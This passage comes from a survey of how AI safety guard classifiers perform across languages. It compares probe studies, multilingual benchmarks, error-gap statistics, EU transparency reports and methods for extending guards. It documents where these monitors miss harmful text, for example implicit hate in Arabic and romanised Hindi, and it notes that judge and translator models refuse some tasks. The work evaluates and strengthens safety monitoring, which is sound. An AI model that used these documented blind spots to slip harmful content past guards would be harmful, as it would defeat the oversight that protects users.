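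A small retained percentage doesn't necessarily mean that a classifier ranks prompts poorly, because the measure doesn't account for how much scores vary within each group. If harmful and harmless English prompts were 20 standard deviations apart, a language that retained 10% would still have a gap of 2 standard deviations and an AUROC of 0.92. But six of the 12 percentages are negative, meaning that harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones, and lowering the threshold would not help in those cases.

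The negative values include those for Swahili and Amharic on Qwen2.5, for which Balani and Panda's easy condition gave an AUROC of at least 0.977. The studies used different prompts. Balani and Panda also rescaled the activations first; without rescaling, a few very large activations can dominate the difference. The disagreement suggests that results for a language depend heavily on the test. Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and name tokenization as a possible confounder, especially for Amharic.

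A probe trained on English may also fail in a language where the model represents harm along a different direction. Training a separate probe in each language can reveal this. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) did so for 18 languages in three chat models. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.85 in all but the lowest of four resource tiers, where the results for Yoruba and Zulu approached chance in late layers. The harmless prompts had the same structure and length as the harmful ones, though the probes could still have relied on word choice. Swahili is in the study's second-lowest tier, so its poor results with English-trained probes may come partly from the English boundary rather than from a lack of information in the model. A classifier trained on Swahili labels might therefore do better.

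### Which problem affects which language

In French, Spanish, Mandarin, Vietnamese and Arabic, the ranking stayed accurate even with look-alike prompts, and AUROC was at least 0.96 on both models. If a classifier built on similar representations misses many texts in these languages, a misplaced threshold is a plausible cause. The ranking also stayed accurate in Hindi, though less so on Qwen.

Swahili and Telugu probably have both problems. The scores separate harmful prompts from ordinary instructions, so a better threshold would catch many of the harmful prompts now missed in everyday traffic. But if the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.79 means catching 75% of harmful prompts would also flag about a third of the harmless look-alikes. How much this matters depends on how many harmless look-alikes users send.

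For Amharic, the same calculation gives about two thirds of the look-alikes, so the evidence points mainly to a loss of separation. Balani and Panda did not test Yoruba or Zulu. The within-language probes suggest that harm in those languages may be hard to detect at all, at least from the late layers of small models. If so, a new threshold would help little, and even local labels might not be enough without a language model that represents the language better.

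### From chat models to trained classifiers

Aziz and colleagues, and Balani and Panda, used simple probes to study the activations of chat models. Neither study tested whether a widely used guard model loses its ranking in the same languages, so applying their results to trained classifiers is an inference. The inference is reasonable when the guard is a fine-tuned language model, because such a guard normally keeps the original model's tokenizer and starts from its representations. But fine-tuning on thousands of labelled texts can change those representations. It could strengthen features that languages share, or tie the guard's classifications more closely to English wording.

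Results from guard models show that pretraining data isn't the only factor in uneven transfer. On the *CultureGuard* (2025) test set, the guard model Nemotron-Safety-Guard-V2 had an F1 of 86 in English but only 50 in Japanese. Aziz and colleagues class Japanese as a high-resource language, so the guard's labels or threshold are more likely causes than a shortage of Japanese text, although F1 alone isn't enough to distinguish between them.

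Chat models are not always least safe in low-resource languages either. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial models in ten languages, and 22 of them gave unsafe answers most often in English. These 22 are not independent, since they include every configuration of Grok and DeepSeek, and many are the same model with different sampling settings. Zhang and colleagues also used a statistical model to separate a language's overall difficulty from the extra difficulty of particular prompts in that language. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in this extra difficulty, although a few severe mistranslations produced extreme values.

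These results are about models' answers, which depend on each company's safety training as well as on how the model represents a language. A developer therefore can't use a language's resource level or a chat model's refusals to infer which languages a guard handles poorly. To tell whether a language shifts the guard's scores or makes harmful and harmless texts harder to separate, the developer needs the guard's own scores in that language, for harmful texts and for harmless texts that resemble them.

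## How large the language gaps are and how to measure them

Several research teams have tested guard models on harmful and harmless texts in many languages and report large gaps between languages. The size of a gap depends on the threshold, who wrote the texts and the number of texts per language.

### Both kinds of error in eleven languages

In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five downloadable systems: a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, PolyGuard, and two versions of Qwen3Guard with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The test cases, written or checked by native speakers, came from HateCheck, an English test for hate-speech detectors, and its multilingual version. In each language, 138 to 145 cases were implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs, profanity or explicit insults. Another 882 to 973 were harmless but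 looked similar, for example because they quoted a hateful remark to condemn it. PolyGuard and both versions of Qwen3Guard judged all of the implicit hate and at least 418 of the harmless cases per language.

The table shows seven of the eleven languages. The researchers counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as not flagged. The last column gives the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers who labelled the same cases. Balanced accuracy can be compared with the AUROC because the two are equal for yes-or-no verdicts.

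| Language | Qwen3Guard-8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard-8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | AUROC, Qwen3Guard-0.6B | AUROC, Qwen3Guard-8B | AUROC, PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| French | 30.3% | 12.1% | 63.0% | 5.0% | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
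| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 63.9% | 2.9% | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Mandarin | 23.0% | 24.3% | 61.2% | 5.7% | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Qwen3Guard-8B missed 8.6% of the implicit hate in English, 63.4% in Arabic and 77.1% in romanised Hindi (Hindi in Latin letters). The gap in AUROC between the best and worst language was also larger for the larger models, at 0.20 for the small Qwen3Guard, 0.29 for the 8B version and 0.33 for PolyGuard. In Arabic, AUROC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 0.54, while the average over the other nine languages rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both the 8B version and PolyGuard.

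In Arabic, the 8B version missed more hate than the small one (63.4% against 49.7%), mostly because it flagged less overall. It also flagged fewer harmless cases (28.7% against 43.4%) and was slightly better at ranking hateful cases above harmless ones. In English, the 8B version had lower rates of both errors.

Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem in Arabic. If the scores for hateful and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.59 means that catching 75% of the hate would require flagging about 64% of the harmless cases, compared with 23% in English. The Arabic cases were not unusually hard for people, since native speakers did about as well in Arabic (0.86) as in Mandarin (0.85), while Qwen3Guard-8B did far worse in Arabic.

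The five systems ranked the cases reliably less well than native speakers did in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. Three of the four exceptions are in French, where native speakers labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless cases as hateful. The standard for English is unusually high because HateCheck kept only cases on which most annotators agreed.

All three guards flagged fewer harmless cases in romanised Hindi than in any other language, but they also missed more hate there. The word list contains Hindi words only in Devanagari, the usual script, so it flagged none of the harmless romanised cases and missed all of the hate. A classifier that gives low scores to text it can't interpret will have few false positives and many misses. Both error rates can also be high in the same language. PolyGuard flagged more harmless cases in Arabic than in any other language and missed more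 hate there than anywhere except in romanised Hindi. An evaluation therefore needs both error rates for every language.

The figures probably overstate how poorly the guards perform their intended task, which is to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy. A hateful remark isn't a request. But this mismatch exists in every language, so it explains the high overall error rates better than it explains the difference between English and Arabic.

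Sabadin and colleagues also have a commercial interest in the subject. Two of them founded Tuteliq, and the third advises it. The company develops detectors that classify messages by what they do rather than by the words they contain, the approach the paper recommends. The researchers did not test that approach or any Tuteliq product. They published their code and the result for every case so that others can check the figures.

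### How large a gap chance alone produces

The difference between the best and worst language tends to exaggerate how unequal a guard is. Suppose a guard has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and the test contains 100 cases per language. The observed error rate in one language then has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The highest and lowest of ten random draws from a bell curve are on average 3.08 standard deviations apart, so the expected gap is

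$$3.08\times\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{100}}\approx 0.092$$

or 9.2 points. The guard treats all ten languages equally, but a table of results might show 6% errors in one language and 15% in another. Sabadin and colleagues simulated the gap for other test sizes, again with a true error rate of 10% everywhere.

| Languages compared | 50 cases each | 100 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
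|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 points | 3.4 points | 1.7 points | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 9.7 points | 6.9 points | 3.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 12.9 points | 9.2 points | 4.6 points | 3.3 points |
| 20 | 15.5 points | 11.1 points | 5.6 points | 4.0 points |

Quadrupling the number of test cases only halves the gap expected by chance. Adding languages widens it, so an evaluation that covers more of them will tend to report a larger gap for the same guard.

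Researchers often calculate a margin of error with a bootstrap, which redraws cases at random from the observed ones and recalculates the result many times. This works badly for the gap between the highest and lowest rates. That gap can't be negative, and in the simulations the bootstrap interval never included zero when the true gap was zero. When the true gap was 10 points, intervals meant to contain it 95% of the time did so only 64% to 76% of the time.

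A permutation test is more suitable. It pools the verdicts from all languages, randomly reassigns them so that each language has the same number as before, and recalculates the gap. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large the gap would typically be if language made no difference. The p-value is the share of repetitions with a gap at least as large as the observed one.

The test must also allow for cases that resemble each other. HateCheck builds many of its cases from templates, for example by inserting the names of different groups into the same sentence. A guard that misses one such case will probably miss others from the same template, so Sabadin and colleagues shuffled whole templates instead of single cases. With only about 20 templates for implicit hate in each language, the gap expected by chance was about 1.7 times as large as it would be with independent cases. Because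 that gap shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, 140 cases from these templates give only about as much information as 48 independent ones.

For Qwen3Guard-8B, the gap between languages in missed hate was 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance. Without romanised Hindi, the gap was 54.9 points, compared with 20.1 (p < 0.001 for both). The gap in false positives was 11.2 points, slightly less than the 11.6 expected by chance, so the differences in how often the model flagged harmless cases in each language, including its low rate in romanised Hindi, could be due to chance.

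Subtracting the chance gap from the observed gap is not a reliable way to estimate the true gap. When two languages are as far behind the others as Arabic and romanised Hindi are here, chance has little effect on which language comes last, so subtracting 23.5 points would understate the gap. Sabadin and colleagues recommend also reporting the worst language's error rate with its margin of error.

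By one estimate, a test needs about 200 independent cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting that one language has a 20% error rate when the others have 10%. Detecting a 15% error rate takes about 800 cases per language. A developer who wants separate results for harmful and harmless texts, or for each type of harm, needs that many cases per language in each group.

### Guards and general models in African languages

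None of those eleven languages is low-resource. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested guards and general language models in ten African languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Amharic and Wolof, with about 1,000 test prompts in each. The general model Grok 3 wrote scenarios set in the relevant countries, then two harmless and two harmful prompts for each scenario, all in English. Three native speakers of the relevant African language labelled each prompt. Google Translate then translated the prompts, and annotators checked the translations for errors and changes in meaning. The labels therefore reflect local judgment of the English text, not of the translations.

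Nearly half of the guards had a weighted F1 of 53.1% or less. This score is the average of the F1 for harmful prompts and the F1 for harmless ones, weighted by how common each kind is. With about equal numbers of each, random guessing would score about 50%, so these guards were hardly better than chance. The Llama Guard models and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while the other guards tended to flag harmless ones.

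General models did better than the guards. Commercial ones mostly made far fewer errors of both kinds. The best open model, AfriqueQwen3.5-9B, which is a general model with additional training on African languages, scored 90.6%. The guards may have done worse partly because of their policies rather than how well they process the languages, since the test covers some harms that safety datasets seldom include, such as emotional manipulation.

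The prompts are probably easier to classify than real ones. In four of the ten languages, the three annotators agreed on every prompt. In one published example, the harmful prompt openly asks for a fraudulent message, and its harmless counterpart asks how to register a charity. A guard that does poorly on such prompts would presumably do worse on less obvious ones.

Azime and colleagues also trained their own guard, which has only 270 million parameters. They fine-tuned AfroXLMR, a model that already covered African languages, on prompts in the ten languages and English, including additional English prompts about 40 African countries. They report that the guard is competitive with models up to 30 times its size, although it does better in English than in the African languages.

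This result is encouraging for developers with little computing power, but the comparison favours the small guard. The same language model wrote the guard's training and test prompts by the same procedure, so the guard may have learned features of that model's style. Azime and colleagues also compared it with a larger guard, ShieldGemma-9B, that scored only 53.1% on the African languages. A comparison with AfriqueQwen3.5-9B would be a better test of the small guard.

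*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guards can apply locally written rules. It started with questions from 155 experts in six African countries, including health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how an assistant should behave. Other models then wrote one conversation in which the assistant follows the rules and one in which it breaks them. Google Translate translated everything into ten African languages. The table gives F1 scores for ten of the 15 models tested.

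| Model | Type | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | guard, fixed policy | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | guard, fixed policy | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard 7B | guard, fixed policy | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B | guard, fixed policy | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | guard, reads the rules | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
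| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | guard, reads the rules | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| gpt-oss 20B | general | 98.5 | 81.4 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss 120B | general | 94.2 | 80.3 | 64.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | general | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 671B | general | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

Guards with a fixed policy use their own categories of harm, so their low scores in English are unsurprising. PolyGuard's scores are steady across the three settings but low. For comparison, if half of the conversations break a rule, a guard that flagged every conversation would get an F1 of about 67.

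All seven general models had F1 scores of at least 94 in English and between 65 and 81 when both the rules and the conversation were in an African language. The language of the rules accounted for part of this drop, since 11 of the 15 models had a lower F1 when both were in an African language than when only the conversation was. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model lost almost 30 points when the rules were also in an African language.

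Abdullahi and colleagues conclude that general models interpret policies better than specialised guards do, but comparisons between models of equal size are less clear. When everything was in an African language, the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard did slightly better than the general model it is based on, while the 120-billion version did much worse than its base model. The researchers suspect that heavier safety training tied the larger guard too closely to English. That can't be the whole explanation, because the larger general model also did worse than the smaller general model.

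Some of the differences between languages may be due to chance. With everything translated, the average error rate was highest in Nyanja (44%) and Luganda (42%), which also had the fewest test items (39 and 74, respectively). Swahili, with 435 items, had an error rate of 24%. But small samples don't explain every bad result. With English rules, Ewe had the highest error rate (41%), and it had 345 items.

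### What an average over languages hides

Developers of multilingual guards often report one figure for all languages together. *SingGuard* (Ant Group's SingGuard Team, 2026) does this when it compares the team's guard with others on two multilingual prompt sets, PolyGuardPrompts and RTP-LX. The next table shows recall for six of the guards, along with false-positive rates calculated from the report's accuracy, precision and recall.

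| Guard | PolyGuardPrompts: recall | PolyGuardPrompts: false positives | RTP-LX: recall | RTP-LX: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 58% | 2% | 29% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 64% | 2% | 39% | 3% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 75% | 3% | 35% | 3% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 87% | 9% | 83% | 29% |
| GraniteGuardian | 79% | 15% | 93% | 61% |
| SingGuard-8B | 89% | 10% | 86% | 19% |

In loose mode, Qwen3Guard caught only 35% of the unsafe prompts in RTP-LX. Strict mode, which also flags "controversial" texts, raised this to 83% but flagged almost ten times as many harmless prompts. Many of the unsafe prompts that loose mode missed had therefore been labelled "controversial", the category between safe and unsafe.

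The same choice affects the eleven-language results from Sabadin and colleagues, who used the loose setting. When they tried the strict setting on the small Qwen3Guard, the model flagged 78% to 85% of the harmless cases in ten of the languages and 68% in romanised Hindi. A report on language gaps should therefore state the threshold or give results for several thresholds.

*SingGuard* attributes the low recall to guards flagging too little in languages other than English. That may be true, but the tables don't show it, because they average over all languages without reporting English separately. Recall may instead be low because RTP-LX contains material that many guards' policies allow.

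A guard that doesn't distinguish between texts at all can also get a high average F1. GraniteGuardian had the highest F1 for replies in RTP-LX, 0.973, with a recall of 99.99%. Its accuracy and precision were both about 94.8%, which is what a guard gets if it flags practically every reply in a set where about 95% are unsafe. The strict Qwen3Guard and SingGuard's own models scored slightly lower but let some replies through.

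### Translated and native-written tests

Machine translation is the cheapest way to test a guard in many languages. It also keeps the content the same, so differences in results don't come from one language having harder cases. But the translations may be wrong. Abdullahi and colleagues had an automatic scorer rate theirs from 0 to 100. Conversations in the ten languages they kept averaged above 92, but the rules averaged only 43 in Igbo, 49 in Nyanja and 54 in Yoruba. In Tumbuka, an eleventh language, both averages were close to zero. They dropped Tumbuka and every item scoring below 70, which left Igbo with 98 of its 388 test items.

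Without such a filter, a guard could appear to fail because a rule no longer made sense in translation. But the filter may make the test too easy, since it keeps the sentences that translate well. The cut-off of 70 came from checks by native speakers of only four languages, with 20 items each.

Even a correctly translated test may overstate how well a guard performs in another language. According to Sabadin and colleagues, developers of multilingual guards rely heavily on machine translations of English safety data for training. A machine-translated test resembles that training data more than it resembles what people write, and it leaves out insults, institutions and conflicts that have no English equivalent.

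Results for Arabic give some indication of how much measured performance depends on the test. Balani and Panda tested their probes on machine translations, and the probes ranked harmful Arabic prompts above harmless look-alikes with an AUROC of at least 0.96. The guards in Sabadin and colleagues' study reached at most 0.59 on Arabic cases written by native speakers. Translation can't account for the whole difference, because the studies also covered different types of harm and classifier, and Balani and Panda had trained their probes on the English originals of the test prompts. Oppong and colleagues compared literal translations with locally rewritten prompts in four African languages and found similar results for both, although they studied the activations of chat models rather than guards.

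Tests written by native speakers have the opposite weakness, because the cases may be harder in one language than in another. Multilingual HateCheck, for example, covers the same types of cases in each language but with different sentences. Having native speakers judge the cases without seeing the correct labels can help reveal differences in difficulty. If people do equally well in two languages but the guard does not, the difficulty of the cases probably doesn't explain the guard's gap.

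A language model that grades the results can introduce another bias. Azime and colleagues tried several models as judges of chatbots' replies and found that some often blocked the task. For replies to harmful prompts, Gemini 3.8 Flash returned no judgment in 5% of cases in English and 36% in the African languages. A study that left out these cases would lose far more of its African-language data, and the missing cases probably wouldn't be a random sample. The researchers chose GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in about 0.1% of cases both in English and in the African languages.

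### Dialect, mixed language and script

Gaps also exist within a language. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. English has more training data than any other language, so a shortage of English text can't explain this. The labels were part of the cause. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them which dialect it was probably in.

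Biased labels distort test results as well as training. If annotators wrongly mark harmless dialect as offensive, a classifier that flags it will count as correct, and its measured false-positive rate will be too low. This is one reason to have people who speak the dialect label the test data.

Some groups use slurs among themselves in a friendly or defiant way. HateCheck tested four classifiers on such uses in 2021, and they got only about 18% to 40% right, although they handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. The small Qwen3Guard, from 2025, still wrongly flagged 52% of these cases.

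There is much less evidence on messages that mix languages. Many people write them, but most safety tests include none. A 2018 dataset of hate speech in mixed Hindi and English was, to its creators' knowledge, the first of its kind.

The guards may have failed in romanised Hindi because the script was unfamiliar, but the test contained no Hindi in Devanagari for comparison. Romanised text isn't equally difficult for every model. The older toxicity classifier missed only 18.6% of the hate in romanised Hindi, and its AUROC there was 0.64, low but higher than in any of its other languages. Unfamiliar script can't be the only problem, because the guards did almost as badly in Arabic, which the test presents in its usual script.

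### What platforms report under European law

Evidence from systems in use is much harder to find, though the European Union's Digital Services Act requires some disclosure. As Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) explain in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Article 15 requires online services to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Article 42 requires very large platforms, those with more than 45 million users in the EU, to break these indicators down by official language.

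Early reports were difficult to compare. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that many platforms didn't explain their methods clearly and that their reports varied in structure. The EU has since introduced a common template that covers accuracy, precision, recall and the method used to calculate them. The first reports in this format were due at the end of February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

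In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined these reports for the eight largest social media platforms. The platforms followed the new rules to varying degrees, and all eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. Even simple counts can be doubtful. For example, YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million people.

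Accuracy figures from different platforms may not measure the same thing, because the law doesn't define accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform can recheck a random sample of its decisions, count the decisions that users did not overturn on appeal, or describe its accuracy in words. The first two methods can give very different results. Suppose a platform automatically removes 10,000 posts in each of two languages, and 2,000 of the removals in each are wrong. A random sample would show an accuracy of about 80% in both. If 1,000 users successfully appeal in one language and only 100 in the other, counting appeals would show 90% and 99%. The language whose speakers rarely appeal looks better, even though the platform made the same number of mistakes in both.

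Appeals show that errors are common. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed. But people are more likely to appeal decisions they think are wrong, so 30% is not the overall error rate. These figures also combine all languages and don't separate automated decisions from human ones.

Recall is harder to report than precision. The template includes recall on "automatically removed content", but recall depends on the harmful posts that the system did not remove. A platform has to search for those separately in every language, and the EU has 24 official languages. Small samples would also produce large gaps between languages by chance. If a platform checked 100 posts in each of 20 languages and the true error rate was 10% in all of them, the expected gap between the highest and lowest measured error rates would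 be 11 percentage points.

Those 24 languages don't include Arabic, Hindi or any of the African languages in these studies, so even complete reports would leave out the languages in which researchers have found the largest gaps. The figures also cover social media posts, so they are only indirect evidence about chatbot guards.

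## Ways to extend a classifier to more languages

Native speakers who write and label texts in their own language would provide the best training data, but few developers can pay for that in dozens of languages. Most start from labelled English text and either translate it or use it to train a multilingual model, relying on the model's earlier training in other languages. Others translate users' messages into English, collect data for a single region, or change only the classifier's threshold.

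### Translated training data

Machine translation can turn one labelled English prompt into a labelled prompt in every language the translator can handle. Astroware AI used this method for *HaloGuard 1.0*, a safety classifier released in July 2026 that covers 46 languages. At first the developers translated only the harmful prompts, and an early version learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. They then translated each harmful prompt together with a harmless one on the same topic, so that both labels occur in every language. Harmless prompts outnumber harmful ones by about two or three to one in the translated data, although the developers call it balanced.

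Language models translated the data, and some of them responded to harmful prompts with a refusal in the target language instead of a translation. One Swahili refusal ended up in the data with a "harmless" label because the filter recognised only English refusals. The developers now compare each translation with 16 typical refusals in several languages and drop it if the meaning is too close. They also remove translations that keep repeating the same words, a fault in more than a quarter of one model's Yoruba output. A third check uses a language model to test whether a translation kept the harmful intent. In an Amharic pilot, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate. The developers therefore turned it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, which leaves some of the hardest languages to translate with the fewest checks.

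The table shows the developer's own results for the two sizes of the guard, with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters.

| Language group | Harmless flagged, 0.8B | Harmful missed, 0.8B | Harmless flagged, 4B | Harmful missed, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| European | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
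| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

The guard flags harmless prompts in Arabic script, Chinese, Japanese and Korean about as often as English ones, so non-Latin script alone no longer seems to raise the score much. But the smaller version still flags about two thirds of harmless Indic and Southeast Asian prompts, and Astroware AI calls the fix "only partial". There is no result for the seven African languages, although they make up 8.4% of the data.

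The two worst rows, for Indic and Southeast Asian languages, probably cover only Hindi and Thai. The report's overall averages match the averages these rows would produce if the test covered the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, a public test set that includes no other Indic or Southeast Asian languages. If so, the guard's performance in the other 12 languages of those groups is unknown. Astroware AI also adjusted its training data during development based on PolyGuardPrompts results, which may have raised the scores.

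The cause of the high false-positive rates is still unclear. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes them to a shortage of harmful examples, which make up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data. But harmful examples make up even less of the data for the European, Arabic-script and East Asian groups, where the guard does much better. A shortage of harmful examples would also probably make a guard flag less. In preliminary experiments for the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, doubling the proportion of safe examples made a guard more permissive.

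*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) combines translations with real conversations in a training set covering 17 languages. The set has 1.47 million examples translated from an English collection and 0.43 million taken from chatbot logs. Speakers of each language rated 50 items and gave the translations an average score of 81 out of 100. They almost always gave an original and its translation the same safety label.

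PolyGuard had an F1 of 87.1 on PolyGuardPrompts, compared with 68.0 for Llama Guard 3. This comparison favours PolyGuard because the test prompts were translated from the same English collection as its training data. On XSafety, a test set from another source, its F1 was 72 in English but only 35 in other languages. No system in the comparison scored above 45 on the non-English part, so the test itself may partly explain PolyGuard's low score there.

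Translated examples also keep the subjects that English speakers write about. To correct this, *CultureGuard* adapts each example to the local culture before translating it. It then translates the result back into English and keeps the example only if its safety label is unchanged. This check removes many bad translations but may also remove examples whose harm is hard to express in English.

Qwen3Guard covers 119 languages, more than any of the other guards. However, 13 languages supply about 95% of its 1.19 million training examples, and the Qwen Team translated data into only 15 additional languages. For most of the 119 languages, the guard must therefore rely largely on what the underlying model learned in pretraining.

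### Transfer from a few chosen languages

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, rely on such transfer deliberately. They started with XLM-R, a language model pretrained on text in 100 languages, and translated one set of prompts into all 100. For each language, they averaged the model's representations of the prompts into a single point, then clustered the points into eight groups. They picked one or two languages from each group, 13 in total, and fine-tuned XLM-R on about 30,000 labelled English examples and their translations into the other 12.

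The classifier was tested on 11 languages for which it had received no safety training, including Galician, Marathi, Hausa and Georgian. In these languages, the average F1 of the larger version, with 560 million parameters, ranged from 82.6 in Icelandic to 86.3 in Javanese, compared with 86.3 in English.

These averages make the transfer look better than it was. Three of the six test sets contain only harmful prompts, so F1 on them doesn't account for false positives, and a guard that flagged everything would score 100. JBB-Behaviors has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, so flagging everything would score about 67. The guard's F1 on it fell from 78.1 in English to 71.5 in Hausa and 68.6 in Thai. The non-English versions of all six sets are machine translations, like the training data. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, which other researchers collected without translation, the larger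 version of the guard scored only 56.8 and the smaller one 69.4.

Two further experiments support the idea that training transfers between languages. A classifier trained only on Hindi had an F1 of 83.9 in Assamese and 86.1 in Sindhi. Training directly on translations into those languages hardly helped, giving 84.7 and 85.6.

The choice of training language mattered somewhat more. On six Indic languages, training on Hindi gave an F1 of 86.3, and training on Chinese gave 82.7. On six East and Southeast Asian languages, training on Chinese scored higher by less than a point. Training on both languages gave the highest F1 in both groups, 87.6 and 87.4 respectively. The variety of training languages may therefore matter as much as picking the right group, though the combined training set was also larger. Comparing the 13 chosen languages with 13 random ones would show how much the clustering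 contributes.

Bansal and Mishra, who work for the security company Repello AI, report that CREST is more than ten times as fast as large guards. It had an F1 of 92.5 on a set of harmful prompts that mix languages, compared with 76.9 for Llama Guard 3. But the method needs a base model that already represents the new language well, so it helps little with languages missing from XLM-R's pretraining.

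### Translating before classifying

An operator can instead keep an English classifier and translate each message into English before scoring it. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study by researchers at Meta, compared this approach with direct classification in 17 languages. The texts came mostly from social media and online comments. People wrote all of them and labelled them for toxicity, so the results don't depend on translated test sets.

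The best combination of translator and English classifier had a higher AUROC than the best direct classifier in 13 of 16 languages when the direct classifiers were trained on a different kind of text from the test. When a direct classifier was trained on the same kind of text as the test, translation did better in only three of seven languages. An operator with good local training data should therefore usually train a direct classifier.

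Picking the best result after testing favours translation, because combining several translators with several classifiers gives more chances of a high score. But translation still gave better results in 12 of 16 languages when the researchers used the same multilingual classifier with and without translation.

The advantage of translation was larger in languages with more web text and better translation systems. Translation therefore helps least where labelled data is scarcest, and using it everywhere could widen the gap between languages. But in six of seven low-resource languages, translating a text and giving it to a small English classifier was more accurate than asking Llama 3.1 8B to judge the text, whether or not Llama was given a translation.

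Translation errors limit how well the classifier can do. Suppose an English classifier has 75% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and translation preserves the harmful meaning in a share m of harmful texts. If the classifier treats the remaining texts as harmless ones, overall recall is

$$0.75\,m+0.01\,(1-m)$$

or 68% if m is 90% and 38% if m is 50%. A better English classifier can't recover the lost meaning, because its input no longer contains it. Errors can also add harm, as when a literal translation makes a harmless idiom sound violent. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, warn that such changes in meaning are especially likely in dialect, mixed-language text and languages with complex word forms.

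Translators based on chat models may also refuse to translate toxic text. The refusal is usually a polite sentence that an English classifier would probably label as safe, so the operator has to detect refusals separately. The Meta researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on translation examples, which reduced refusals in every language. The whole system's AUROC rose in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly high-resource ones, but detection got worse in some low-resource languages.

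The main running cost is an extra model call for every message that isn't in English. The extra call also delays the verdict, which is a particular problem for guards that check a reply while the model is still writing it.

### A model built for one place

People in Singapore often mix English, Chinese, Malay and local slang in one sentence, a style known as Singlish. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier for such text. Singapore's government uses the classifier on its own AI platform.

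Tan and colleagues trained the classifier on 26,207 texts. About 20,300 are comments from local forums, 2,100 are comments that a language model rewrote as chatbot requests, and 3,800 come from public English datasets. To label the texts, they used the three of six language models that agreed best with human annotators, and they discarded texts on which the three disagreed.

An OpenAI model converts each text into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. A small network with 850,000 parameters then gives an overall verdict and a score for each of six types of harm. Only this network needs training, which takes less than two minutes on an ordinary processor. Fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 on the same kind of data took 16 hours on a specialised graphics card. The two approaches did about equally well on the team's own test set, but Llama Guard scored four points higher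 on a public one.

Local data accounted for most of the performance. Training on the local comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3, training on the public English datasets alone gave 45.3, and combining them gave 81.5. On RabakBench, a test set for Singapore, LionGuard 2 had an F1 of 88.1 in Singlish, compared with 69.6 for the best of the other commercial and public systems. LionGuard 2 also scored higher than the other systems in Chinese and Malay, although its training data contained these languages only as part of Singlish.

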